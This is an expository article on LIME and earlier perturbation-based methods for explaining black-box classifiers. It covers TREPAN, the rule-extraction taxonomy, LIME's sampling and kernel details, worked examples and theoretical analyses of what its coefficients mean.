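# LIME and perturbation-based explanations of black-box models

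## Black-box models and explanation by questioning

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a 2016 method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It changes the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small, readable model to the results, all without looking inside the original model. Since the 1990s, researchers had been explaining neural networks by querying them and learning from the outputs, and much of the vocabulary around LIME comes from that older work.

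A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. A bank that decides on loans, for example, has records of each former borrower's features (facts such as income, debts, years in the present job and missed payments) and of whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. The bank can then enter a new applicant's features and get a prediction, often as class probabilities, such as 0.62 for "will repay" and 0.38 for "will not". If the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.7, this applicant gets no loan.

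A black-box model is one that people use only through its inputs and outputs, whether its inside is secret or merely too complex to read. Suppose a loan applicant asks why a bank's model made its decision. If the bank bought the model from a supplier who keeps it secret, it has only the inputs and outputs to go on. A bank that built the model itself and has every internal number on file may be hardly better off. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gave several reasons. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on, and even the networks of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others and need not always run in the same direction, so nobody can work it out in isolation. The hidden units, those between input and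 output, often match no concept a loan officer would recognize. A meaningful property may be spread over many units, and each unit may play a part in many properties.

A post hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't constrain the training itself. The alternative is to keep the model simple while building it. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs ("nearly everyone with two missed payments gets a refusal"), and a local explanation accounts for the output on one input (this applicant, with these debts). El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) use the words in these senses in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers. Older texts may use "local" and "global" differently. In Craven's thesis, "local" rules describe single units inside the network and "global" rules relate the network's inputs to its outputs, whether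 the rules cover one applicant or many.

Many post hoc explanations take the form of a surrogate model: a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that someone fits to the outputs of the black-box model instead of to the true outcomes. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. For labels it is a plain proportion, which Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, write as

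fidelity = (1/N) × Σ I[ f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) ]

where f is the network, g the surrogate, and I counts 1 for each of the N inputs on which the two labels agree and 0 for the rest.

### Getting rules out of a network

Early researchers wanted rules of the form "if this and this, then that". El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988, with many more in the 1990s, then a lull and a recent revival. By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need classifying, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. A follow-up by Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), *Truth will come to light*, calls it the ADT taxonomy, after its creators' initials. It compares methods by the form and quality of their rules, the computation they need, their demands on the network's design or training, and their "translucency". Translucency,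 which is how much of the network's internals a method uses, is the source of the taxonomy's lasting terms.

Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, restates the distinction between decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods. A decompositional method treats the network as a set of separate units, derives rules for each unit from its weights, and then merges the rules. A pedagogical method treats the network "as a single entity or alternatively as a 'black box'" and looks for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods combine elements of both.

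A toy network from Craven's thesis illustrates the difference. It has five yes/no features, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and one output unit. The output is "yes" when the weights of the features that are present add up to more than 9. Someone working decompositionally reads the weights and sees that features 1 and 2 are enough if feature 5 is absent, because 6 + 4 is 10. Two more rules follow in the same way. Someone working pedagogically tries all 32 combinations without seeing the weights, finds that 8 give "yes", and looks for the pattern. Both find that feature 4 has no effect and that the output is "yes" when feature 1 is present along with at least two of the conditions "feature 2 present", "feature 3 present" and "feature 5 absent".

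The number of possible rules soon becomes too large to try them all. With n yes/no features, there are 3ⁿ rules that join conditions by "and", since each feature can appear, appear negated, or be left out. That makes 243 rules for five features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Early methods searched this space but capped the length of the rules to keep the search manageable. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) replaced the search with ordinary machine learning, with the network supplying the labels. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits that paper with introducing the pedagogical approach and the 1995 survey with naming it.

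The name misleads. A pedagogical explanation is not one designed for teaching people, and the definition does not require that anyone find it instructive. Diederich defines the word without saying why the three authors chose it. The nearest thing to a reason is a remark by Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, that in these methods "extracting an explanation is seen as a learning process". The network would then stand where a teacher stands, and the extraction algorithm would be the pupil. That fits the 1994 paper well, though it remains a guess about what the authors had in mind. (The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale later took the term into law, in the same technical sense.)

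More recent writers tend to translate the old terms into newer ones. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) equates pedagogical with model-agnostic, meaning applicable to any model that accepts queries, and decompositional with model-specific. This is nearly right, but the boundaries of the pedagogical category are unclear. Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) checks a candidate rule by pushing ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which requires knowing the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) nevertheless list it as pedagogical in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, while Corbett-Clark gives it a class of its own. LIME is pedagogical in the strict sense because it uses only the model's answers to queries.

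The main advantage of staying outside the model is that the method can be applied to more models. Decompositional methods need the weights, and Diederich notes that the basic search for rules at a single unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs to that unit. Most such methods also handled only shallow networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have since overcome much of this limitation with ECLAIRE, a decompositional algorithm that works on deep networks in polynomial time. They criticize pedagogical methods for ignoring the intermediate layers and so making no use of the representations the network has learned.

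### TREPAN

The 1994 method accepted only features with discrete values and was tested on networks without hidden units. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, which has neither limit. Its surrogate is a decision tree, a chart of tests that branches from a single question at the top until every path ends in a label. The tree is a global explanation, meaning that one chart describes the whole network.

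The network serves as the oracle, the paper's term for whatever returns a label for a query. TREPAN first sends the network all the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's. The tree is therefore a model of the network, and only indirectly a model of heart disease or voting.

TREPAN then grows the tree one test at a time. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm chooses each test using only the training examples that reach that point. Few examples reach the lower parts of the tree, so the tests there are often poor. TREPAN therefore generates more examples. It passes the tests on the path so far to the oracle, which draws a random value for every feature within those constraints, and the network labels the result. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs, real or generated, before choosing each test. The oracle draws each feature's value separately,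 following that feature's distribution in the training data. A generated patient can therefore combine values that no real patient has, a problem that LIME shares.

TREPAN extends the tree "best first", at the point where fidelity has most to gain. The score of a node n, a point where the tree could branch again, is

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at one node and the tree already matches the network on 90% of them: the score is 0.04. Another node gets only 10% of inputs but matches on half, which gives 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one first. The tests themselves can take the form "at least m of these n conditions", the form that summed up the toy network above. TREPAN finds them by starting from the best single condition and adding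 others while that helps. A branch ends when, with high probability, nearly all inputs that reach it get the same label from the network. The user also caps the size of the whole tree, at 15 tests in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features); finding protein-coding regions in DNA (20,000 examples, 64 features); and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes (435 members, 15 features). For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the data. All results are for test examples held back from training.

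| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that TREPAN extracted from the networks beat the trees that C4.5 learned from the data on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. The TREPAN trees were also smaller. On protein coding, they averaged 10 tests, against 155 for C4.5. But each TREPAN test can list several conditions, and on heart disease the TREPAN trees had slightly more conditions than the C4.5 trees (20.8 against 17.5). Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not try the trees on readers.

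Accuracy measures how often the tree's labels are correct, and fidelity measures how often they match the network's. The two differ because the network makes mistakes. A tree that copied all the network's labels, including the wrong ones, would have perfect fidelity and the same accuracy as the network. On the heart disease data in the table, the tree and the network gave different labels to 5.9 patients in 100. Because there are only two possible labels, one of the models must have been right in each of those cases. The network's accuracy was 2.7 points higher, so it was right in about 4.3 of the 5.9 cases and the tree in about 1.6.

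The promoters are the odder case. The tree disagreed with the network on one example in seven but was only 3 points less accurate, because it was right in about two fifths of those disagreements. It was a respectable classifier but the worst of the four as an account of the network.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters therefore depends on what the tree is for. Zhou argued in *Rule Extraction* (2003) that the field had confused two purposes. Someone using a network to obtain good rules should judge the rules only by accuracy, while someone trying to understand the network should judge them only by fidelity. LIME serves the second purpose, so a surrogate that corrects the model's errors has failed.

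Even high fidelity can mean little when one label is rare. Diederich fitted a decision tree to a support vector machine (another black-box classifier) that identified business news articles with a certain emotional tone. The tree had an error of 1.7% on the 120 articles it learned from, but in cross-validation, which tests the tree on articles left out of the fitting, it missed nearly all the articles in the target class. Only 8 of the 120 articles belonged to that class, so a tree that always answered "other" would have scored 93%.

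The terms and the technique are both still in use. Alsowail and colleagues sort methods into the same three classes and fit a surrogate tree to a network that classifies breast tumours, which yields 14 rules. They call the translation "exact", but only the step from tree to rules is exact. The tree only approximates the network, as they point out, and fidelity measures how closely.

### From one tree to one model per prediction

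The refused applicant could, in principle, get her answer from a TREPAN tree if someone traced her features down it and read off the tests along the way. But a tree small enough to read has to cover every applicant, and it will not match the network everywhere. If its label for her differs from the network's, her path ends in an approval, although the network refused her. Even when the labels match, the tests on her path may only roughly approximate how the network treats applicants like her. A larger tree would match the network better but be harder to read.

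Craven's thesis already acknowledged that in some fields nobody needs a complete description of the model, only explanations of individual classifications. RULENEG, a method from that time that Pop, Hayward and Diederich described in 1994, starts from a single input. It reverses the input's features one by one and adds to the rule each feature whose reversal changes the network's label. Duch sets out the steps in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*. On the toy network, for an input with only features 1 and 2 present, they produce the correct rule "features 1 and 2 present, feature 5 absent". If feature 3 is also present, the resulting rule is wrong. Reversing feature 2, 3 or 5 alone no longer changes the label, because the other two conditions compensate, so the rule shrinks to "feature 1 present", which is not enough for a "yes".

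LIME also starts from a single input, but it changes many features at once, in random combinations. Like TREPAN, it queries the black-box model on generated inputs, but it does not build a single tree to explain the whole model. TREPAN already limited its queries at each branch of the tree to inputs that reach that branch. LIME gives more weight to queries close to the input being explained, and fits a small model that has to match the black-box model only near that input. Explaining the result for the next applicant requires new queries and a new small model.

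## How LIME explains a single prediction

The small model that LIME fits is usually a weighted sum. Each readable part of the input gets a weight, and the weights of the parts that are present add up to an estimate of the black-box model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

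LIME divides the input into readable units that it can switch on and off, and it usually queries the model thousands of times on altered versions of the input. It then gives each unit a number and shows only the units with the largest numbers. Papers on LIME use "weight" both for this number and for the closeness of an altered input to the original, so "coefficient" is a less ambiguous name for the number.

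### Altering the input

Models often receive input in a form that is hard for people to read. Many text classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. LIME therefore uses two representations of the same input. In the paper's notation, x is the input as the model receives it, and x′ is its interpretable representation, a list of 1s and 0s that shows whether each readable unit, such as a word or a patch of an image, is present or missing. For the original input, every entry in x′ is 1.

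For each sample, LIME picks at random how many units to keep and then which ones. This gives a row of switches, z′. LIME then uses z′ to build an input z that the model can accept, for instance by deleting the switched-off words from the text, and records the model's output f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. In the paper, f(z) can also be a yes or no, but the public Python package expects probabilities.

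Random sampling is necessary because the number of possible versions grows so fast that a text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion. Each sample requires one query, so the running time depends on the model's speed and the number of samples, N, but not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 samples, a laptop in 2016 took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (here 1,000). Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image classifier from Google, took about ten minutes.

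### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black-box model and G is a set of candidate surrogate models, such as all linear models or all decision trees. L measures how badly a candidate g matches f near x, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a tree. The explanation, ξ(x), is the argmin, meaning the candidate with the smallest sum of L and Ω(g).

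The formula leaves a lot open, and the paper fills it in for one case, the linear surrogate g(z′) = w · z′. This is the sum of the coefficients w of all the units that are on. (The public code also fits an intercept, which is the surrogate's value when every unit is off.) The mismatch L is a weighted squared error, summed over all the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The part in brackets is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. Squaring it makes one gap of 0.2 as costly as four gaps of 0.1. The factor πₓ(z) is the weight of the sample, and it comes from an exponential kernel:

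πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the sample, and σ is the kernel width. The original has distance 0 and weight 1. A sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. With a small σ, only samples that closely resemble the original affect the fit. With a very large σ, all samples count almost equally.

The paper sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero when the number of units with a nonzero coefficient is within a fixed limit, K, and to infinity when it exceeds K. If K is 6, the explanation can't include a seventh word, however much it would improve the fit.

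Finding the best K units exactly would mean trying every possible set of them, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten words out of 50. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of linear regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When the penalty is heavy enough, every coefficient is exactly zero. As the penalty gets lighter, units enter the model, usually the most useful ones first. K-Lasso uses this sequence to select K units. The penalty also shrinks their coefficients towards zero, so K-Lasso then refits the K units by weighted least squares with no penalty.

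### "Not good", worked by hand

Suppose that a sentiment model reads the two-word review "not good" and returns the probability that it is positive. The model gives 0.1 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. With only four versions, there is no need for random sampling, and with two words there is no need for K-Lasso. The surrogate is

g = b + w_good × ("good" present?) + w_not × ("not" present?)

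where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three numbers have to reproduce four outputs.

Take equal weights first. Because the four versions cover every combination once, the least-squares coefficient of a word is simply the average change in the output when someone adds that word. Adding "good" to "not" moves the output from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.3. Adding "good" to the empty text moves it from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. For "not", the two changes are −0.8 (from "good" to "not good") and −0.1 (from the empty text to "not"). So

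w_good = (−0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = +0.05

w_not = (−0.8 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.45

The intercept b has to make the surrogate's average equal to the model's average output, which is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.475. Each word is present in half of the versions, so

b = 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675

For the review itself, the surrogate gives 0.675 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.275, although the model's output is 0.1.

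Now let each deletion multiply a sample's weight by 0.25. (The kernel does this if D is the straight-line distance between the rows of switches and σ is about 0.85.) "Not good" has weight 1, each single word has 0.25, and the empty text has 0.0625. The coefficients are averages of the same changes as before, but the comparison that keeps the other word in place now counts four times as much as the comparison without it:

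w_good = (4 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.4) / 5 = −0.16

w_not = (4 × (−0.8) + 1 × (−0.1)) / 5 = −0.66

The weighted average output is (0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.0625 × 0.5) / 1.5625 = 0.292. Versions that contain a given word make up 80% of the total weight, so

b = 0.292 + 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.948

and the surrogate's value for "not good" is 0.948 − 0.16 − 0.66 = 0.128.

| Text | Model's output | Surrogate, equal weights | Sample weight in second fit | Surrogate, second fit |
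|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 | 1 | 0.128 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.788 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.0625 | 0.948 |

The second fit is much closer for the review itself and much worse for the empty text, which now has very little weight. The sign of "good" has also changed because the word interacts with "not": "good" raises the output when it stands alone and lowers it next to "not". A linear model has only one coefficient for "good", so the fit takes a weighted average of +0.4 and −0.3, with weights that depend on the kernel. The coefficient is positive if each deletion multiplies the sample's weight by more than 0.75 and negative if the factor is below 0.75. As the kernel gets narrower, the coefficient approaches −0.3.

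Both signs are calculated correctly. In this review, deleting "good" raises the model's output from 0.1 to 0.4. But a reader who sees only "good: +0.05" or only "good: −0.16" can't tell that the word can both raise and lower the output, or that the sign shown depends on a setting of the method. This also happens with real reviews. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) plot the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The coefficient is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

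### Text

For text, the units are the distinct words of the document. LIME treats the document as a bag of words, so it ignores word order and handles all copies of a word as one unit. If "good" occurs ten times, LIME keeps or deletes all ten together. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the public package draws each sample by picking a number of distinct words to remove, from one to all of them with equal probability, and then picking that many at random. About half of the samples therefore lack more than half of the document's distinct words.

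The distance D for text is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. Applied to rows of switches, it depends only on how many words are missing. If s of the d distinct words are gone, the sample's weight is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. A sample that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98. With half of them gone the weight is 0.50, and with nine tenths gone it is 0.02. It makes no difference which words are missing. Removing "not" from a review takes it exactly as far from the original as removing "the", even though only one of these deletions reverses the meaning.

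The paper applies LIME to a support vector machine that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier is right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction lists words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to "Atheism". The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this dataset that would not help it classify text from elsewhere.

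The package can also treat each occurrence of a word as a separate unit. It then replaces each removed word with a placeholder ("UNKWORDZ") so that the remaining words keep their positions. The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, but users have to know that and change the setting themselves.

### Images

A single pixel means little to a reader, so for images LIME uses superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels found by a standard image-processing algorithm. The classifier needs a complete image, so LIME switches a superpixel off by painting over it. In the paper, LIME paints it grey. The package uses the superpixel's own average colour by default, but the user can choose another.

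The package also samples images differently from texts. It keeps each superpixel with probability 0.5, so a typical sample has lost about half of the picture and has a weight of about 0.5. With 50 superpixels, the chance that a sample keeps 45 or more is about two in a billion. Apart from the original image, which the package always includes, the fit relies almost entirely on images with large parts missing, and there are no close neighbours for the kernel to weight more heavily.

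Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to a picture that Inception labels "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. They run LIME once for each class with K set to 10 and display only the superpixels with positive coefficients, on a grey background. The guitar is acoustic, so the top label is wrong. The superpixels for "electric guitar" include the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier's mistake was reasonable.

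### Tables

The original LIME paper covers text and images. The version for tables came with the public package, and it needs one more step, because a number such as an income can't simply be absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how this version works. The package first divides the range of each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the data. Suppose the refused loan applicant earns 38,000 and the second income bin runs from 31,000 to 45,000. Her readable unit is "income between 31,000 and 45,000", and the switch is on for any sample whose income falls in that range.

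To create a sample, the package picks a random bin for each numeric feature, then draws a value from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the data in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. For a feature with categories, such as type of housing, it draws a category according to its frequency in the data, and the switch is on if the category matches the applicant's. The model then scores the invented applicant. A coefficient of −0.08 for income would mean that the fitted sum gives a repayment probability 0.08 lower for an income in her range than for one outside it.

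To run tabular LIME in this form, the user needs query access to the model and either a table of data or summary statistics, which provide the bins, means and frequencies. The data need not be the model's training set.

The package also draws each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even if two features are strongly correlated in the data, the samples may not show it. As with TREPAN's generated patients, some samples can be impossible. For example, an invented applicant may be 22 years old and have spent 30 years in her present job.

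Binning also means that LIME measures closeness by how many features have left the applicant's bins, regardless of how far each has moved. An income of 45,500, just over the edge of her bin, counts as the same change as one of 200,000, while 31,500 is still inside her bin and counts as no change. Someone who earns 44,500 and otherwise falls into the same bins as the applicant gets the same sampling scheme and, apart from random variation, the same explanation, even if the model treats their incomes quite differently.

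If users turn the bins off, the package draws numerical features from a bell curve centred on the average of the data, unless they change another setting to centre it on the applicant.

### The defaults of the public package

Most people who use LIME run the public package, often with its default settings. The documentation lists most of these defaults, and the rest are in the code.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
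|---|---|---|---|
| Readable unit | Distinct word | Superpixel | Feature in its bin or category |
| When a unit is off | All copies deleted | Patch in its average colour | Value from another bin or category |
| Units off per sample | Any number from one to all | About half | About three quarters, for quartile bins |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Straight-line |
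| Kernel width | 25 (on distances × 100) | 0.25 | 0.75 × √d |
| Units in the explanation | 10 | All | 10 |

The widths for text and images are the same, since the text code multiplies its distances by 100 before it applies the kernel. For tables, with d features, the literature disagrees. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), but the code computes 0.75 × √d. With 16 features, that is 3.46 against 3. The kernel itself also differs from the paper's. The code takes the square root of the paper's expression, which puts a 2 under the fraction:

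weight = exp( −D² / (2 × width²) )

A width copied from the paper's formula into the package therefore gives a gentler decline than the same number did in the paper.

For tables with binned features, D² is the number of features that have changed bins. Under the code's default, a sample with k of d features changed has weight exp(−k / (1.125d)). A typical sample, with three quarters of its features changed, has weight 0.51. The default weighting is only weakly local, since even a sample that shares no bin with the applicant has weight 0.41, compared with 1 for the original, however many features there are.

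The fitting step has changed as well. The package still offers the lasso, but its default method of choosing units depends on K. If K is six or less, it adds units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. If K is larger, it fits all the units at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. K defaults to ten for text and tables, so the default settings use this second method, not K-Lasso. The last step is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty is negligible with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words. Garreau and von Luxburg find the same for tables unless the kernel is narrow, in which case most sample weights are close to zero and the penalty begins to shrink the coefficients.

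An article that reports "LIME" results may have used the 2016 algorithm or a version of the package with a different replacement colour, kernel and choice of units. Reproducing an explanation requires these settings, as well as the random seed, because each run draws new samples.

### Choosing which predictions to show

One explanation reveals little about a model as a whole, and users rarely have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME ("submodular pick"), which selects a small, varied set of explained cases. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations to read. SP-LIME runs LIME on all candidate cases and enters the absolute values of the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so a word that matters in many documents scores highly. The value of a selection is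 the sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one selected explanation. Each feature counts only once, so a second post explained by "Posting" and "Host" adds nothing. Finding the best selection exactly is computationally hard (NP-hard), so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that raises the value most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. By default, the package explains up to 1,000 randomly chosen cases and selects five.

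### Limits that the authors named

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME must fail in some cases, such as explaining a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image prediction in terms of patches, but sepia is a property of the whole picture, and greying out a few patches leaves the rest as brown as before. LIME will still return a coefficient for each patch, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the hat or the car in the photograph made it "retro". More samples or a better kernel would not help, because no combination of patches can express colour tone.

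The other failure comes from the surrogate. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. "Not good" is a small example. A decision tree with one test for each word would reproduce all four outputs exactly, but no linear model can. The paper's general formula allows trees, and the paper suggests using the measured fit to choose between families of surrogates, but leaves that for later work.

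They also propose showing users how well the surrogate fits the samples. The package returns the weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect fit scores 1. In the "not good" example, R² is 0.63 with equal weights and 0.85 with the narrower kernel. The narrower kernel's surrogate scores higher even though it gives the empty text 0.948 when the model gives 0.5, because that error has a weight of only 0.0625. R² therefore measures the fit on the samples that the kernel weights most heavily, and it can't reveal a poor choice of units or samples.

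Another check is to run LIME on models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, restricting the models so that no prediction used more than ten words. They then used LIME to pick ten words for each prediction, with 15,000 samples per prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that the models had used. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time, did much worse on the trees, since removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. RULENEG had the same weakness on the toy network, and this weakness is the best argument for changing many units at once. However, the test checks only which words LIME lists, not whether their coefficients have the right size or sign. It also uses models that depend on only a few words per prediction, for which a short list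 is most likely to be complete.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) left several practical questions open. It kept K constant and did not study how long an explanation should be for different inputs. SP-LIME had no version for images, because patch 12 of one photograph does not correspond to patch 12 of another, so the columns of the table W would be meaningless. The paper also gave no theory of how many samples are enough.

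## What LIME's weights measure

The 2016 paper gave no theory of the weights that LIME assigns to words, image patches and value ranges. Damien Garreau, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dina Mardaoui have since supplied much of that theory, in two papers on tabular data, one on text and one on images. They study what values the weights approach as the number of samples grows, and whether those values make sense for models simple enough to understand without LIME.

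LIME fits its coefficients by weighted least squares, which has an exact solution made up of averages over the samples. As the number of samples grows, each average approaches a fixed value, and so do the coefficients. Their limits depend only on the model, the input and LIME's settings, and can be worked out on paper for a simple model.

The proofs require far more samples than LIME needs in practice. For ten features with four bins each, and a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the bound for tabular data requires more than 10²⁰ samples to be 95% sure of a total error below 0.1. In simulations by Garreau and von Luxburg, the coefficients from the default 5,000 samples cluster around the predicted values. The limit therefore describes fairly well what users see on average.

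### A comparison between ranges

The formula for tables is simplest when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (average output when the feature stays in its bin − overall average output)

Here p is the number of bins, four by default. Both averages are over LIME's generated inputs, in which all the other features vary freely. The overall average includes the samples where the feature stays in its bin, which makes the difference too small. The factor p/(p − 1) corrects for this exactly, so the coefficient is the average output with the feature in its bin minus the average output with it in any other bin.

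A model with one feature, f = 2x, has an average output of 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average output in the top bin is 1.75, so an instance there has a coefficient of 4/3 × (1.75 − 1) = +1.0. The average in the second bin is 0.75, so the coefficient is 4/3 × (0.75 − 1) = −0.33.

| Bin of x | Average output inside | Average output outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.00 |
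| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.08 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.92 | +0.33 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | +1.00 |

The slope is 2 everywhere, yet LIME gives four different coefficients, two of them negative, because each coefficient compares one range of values with the other ranges. A coefficient doesn't measure the slope, so the reader can't use it to predict the effect of a small increase in x.

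Suppose the bank's model adds the same amount to the repayment probability for every extra 1,000 of income. The refused loan applicant's income is in the second of four bins, so if incomes are spread fairly evenly, LIME reports a negative coefficient for "income between 31,000 and 45,000". The coefficient is negative because two of the three other bins lie above hers. She could easily misread it to mean that income counts against applicants, or that earning a little more would not help.

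Finer bins don't solve this. As their number grows, the coefficient for f = 2x approaches 2x − 1, which is the slope multiplied by x minus its average. At x = 0.3 that is −0.4. To get the slope itself, the user has to turn binning off and lose the readable ranges that were the reason for it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the coefficients of a linear model in the large-sample limit, at least in an idealised case with independent features.

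### What the coefficients get right

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient multiplied by a factor that depends only on the bins. This factor is the feature's mean in the instance's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. If the bank doubles the model's coefficient for income, LIME's coefficient for income doubles too.

That factor differs between features, however, so LIME's coefficients may not rank the features in the same order as the model's own coefficients. Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + 6x₂, with both features spread evenly from 0 to 1. For an instance in the top bin of x₁ and the third bin of x₂, LIME gives each feature a coefficient of +1.0, although the model's slope for x₂ is three times its slope for x₁. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found the same problem in a simplified version of LIME.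 Their model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, which is equally steep in both features, but the LIME coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. They advise readers not to attach much importance to the sizes of the coefficients.

A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This holds for any model with bounded outputs, however non-linear. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a model of wine quality that ignored six of its features, and all six coefficients were close to zero.

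A clearly non-zero coefficient shows that the model uses a feature, but that feature may not predict the outcome on its own. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can assign importance to "suppressor variables", which help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus background hum and a second records only the hum. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. LIME correctly gives the second sensor a coefficient because the model depends on it, but anyone who takes the coefficients as a guide to what predicts the signal will be misled.

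If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. This makes complicated models easier to analyse. For example, the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. A slight change to a model's outputs also changes the coefficients only slightly.

### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

A coefficient of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. In the simplified version of LIME, a sample's weight depends on how far its values have moved, rather than on how many features have changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ again with a kernel width of 0.53 instead of 1. The coefficient of x₂ disappeared, although the kernel was still wide enough to give x₁ a nonzero coefficient. A user would have concluded that the model ignores x₂, when it depends on x₂ as heavily as on x₁.

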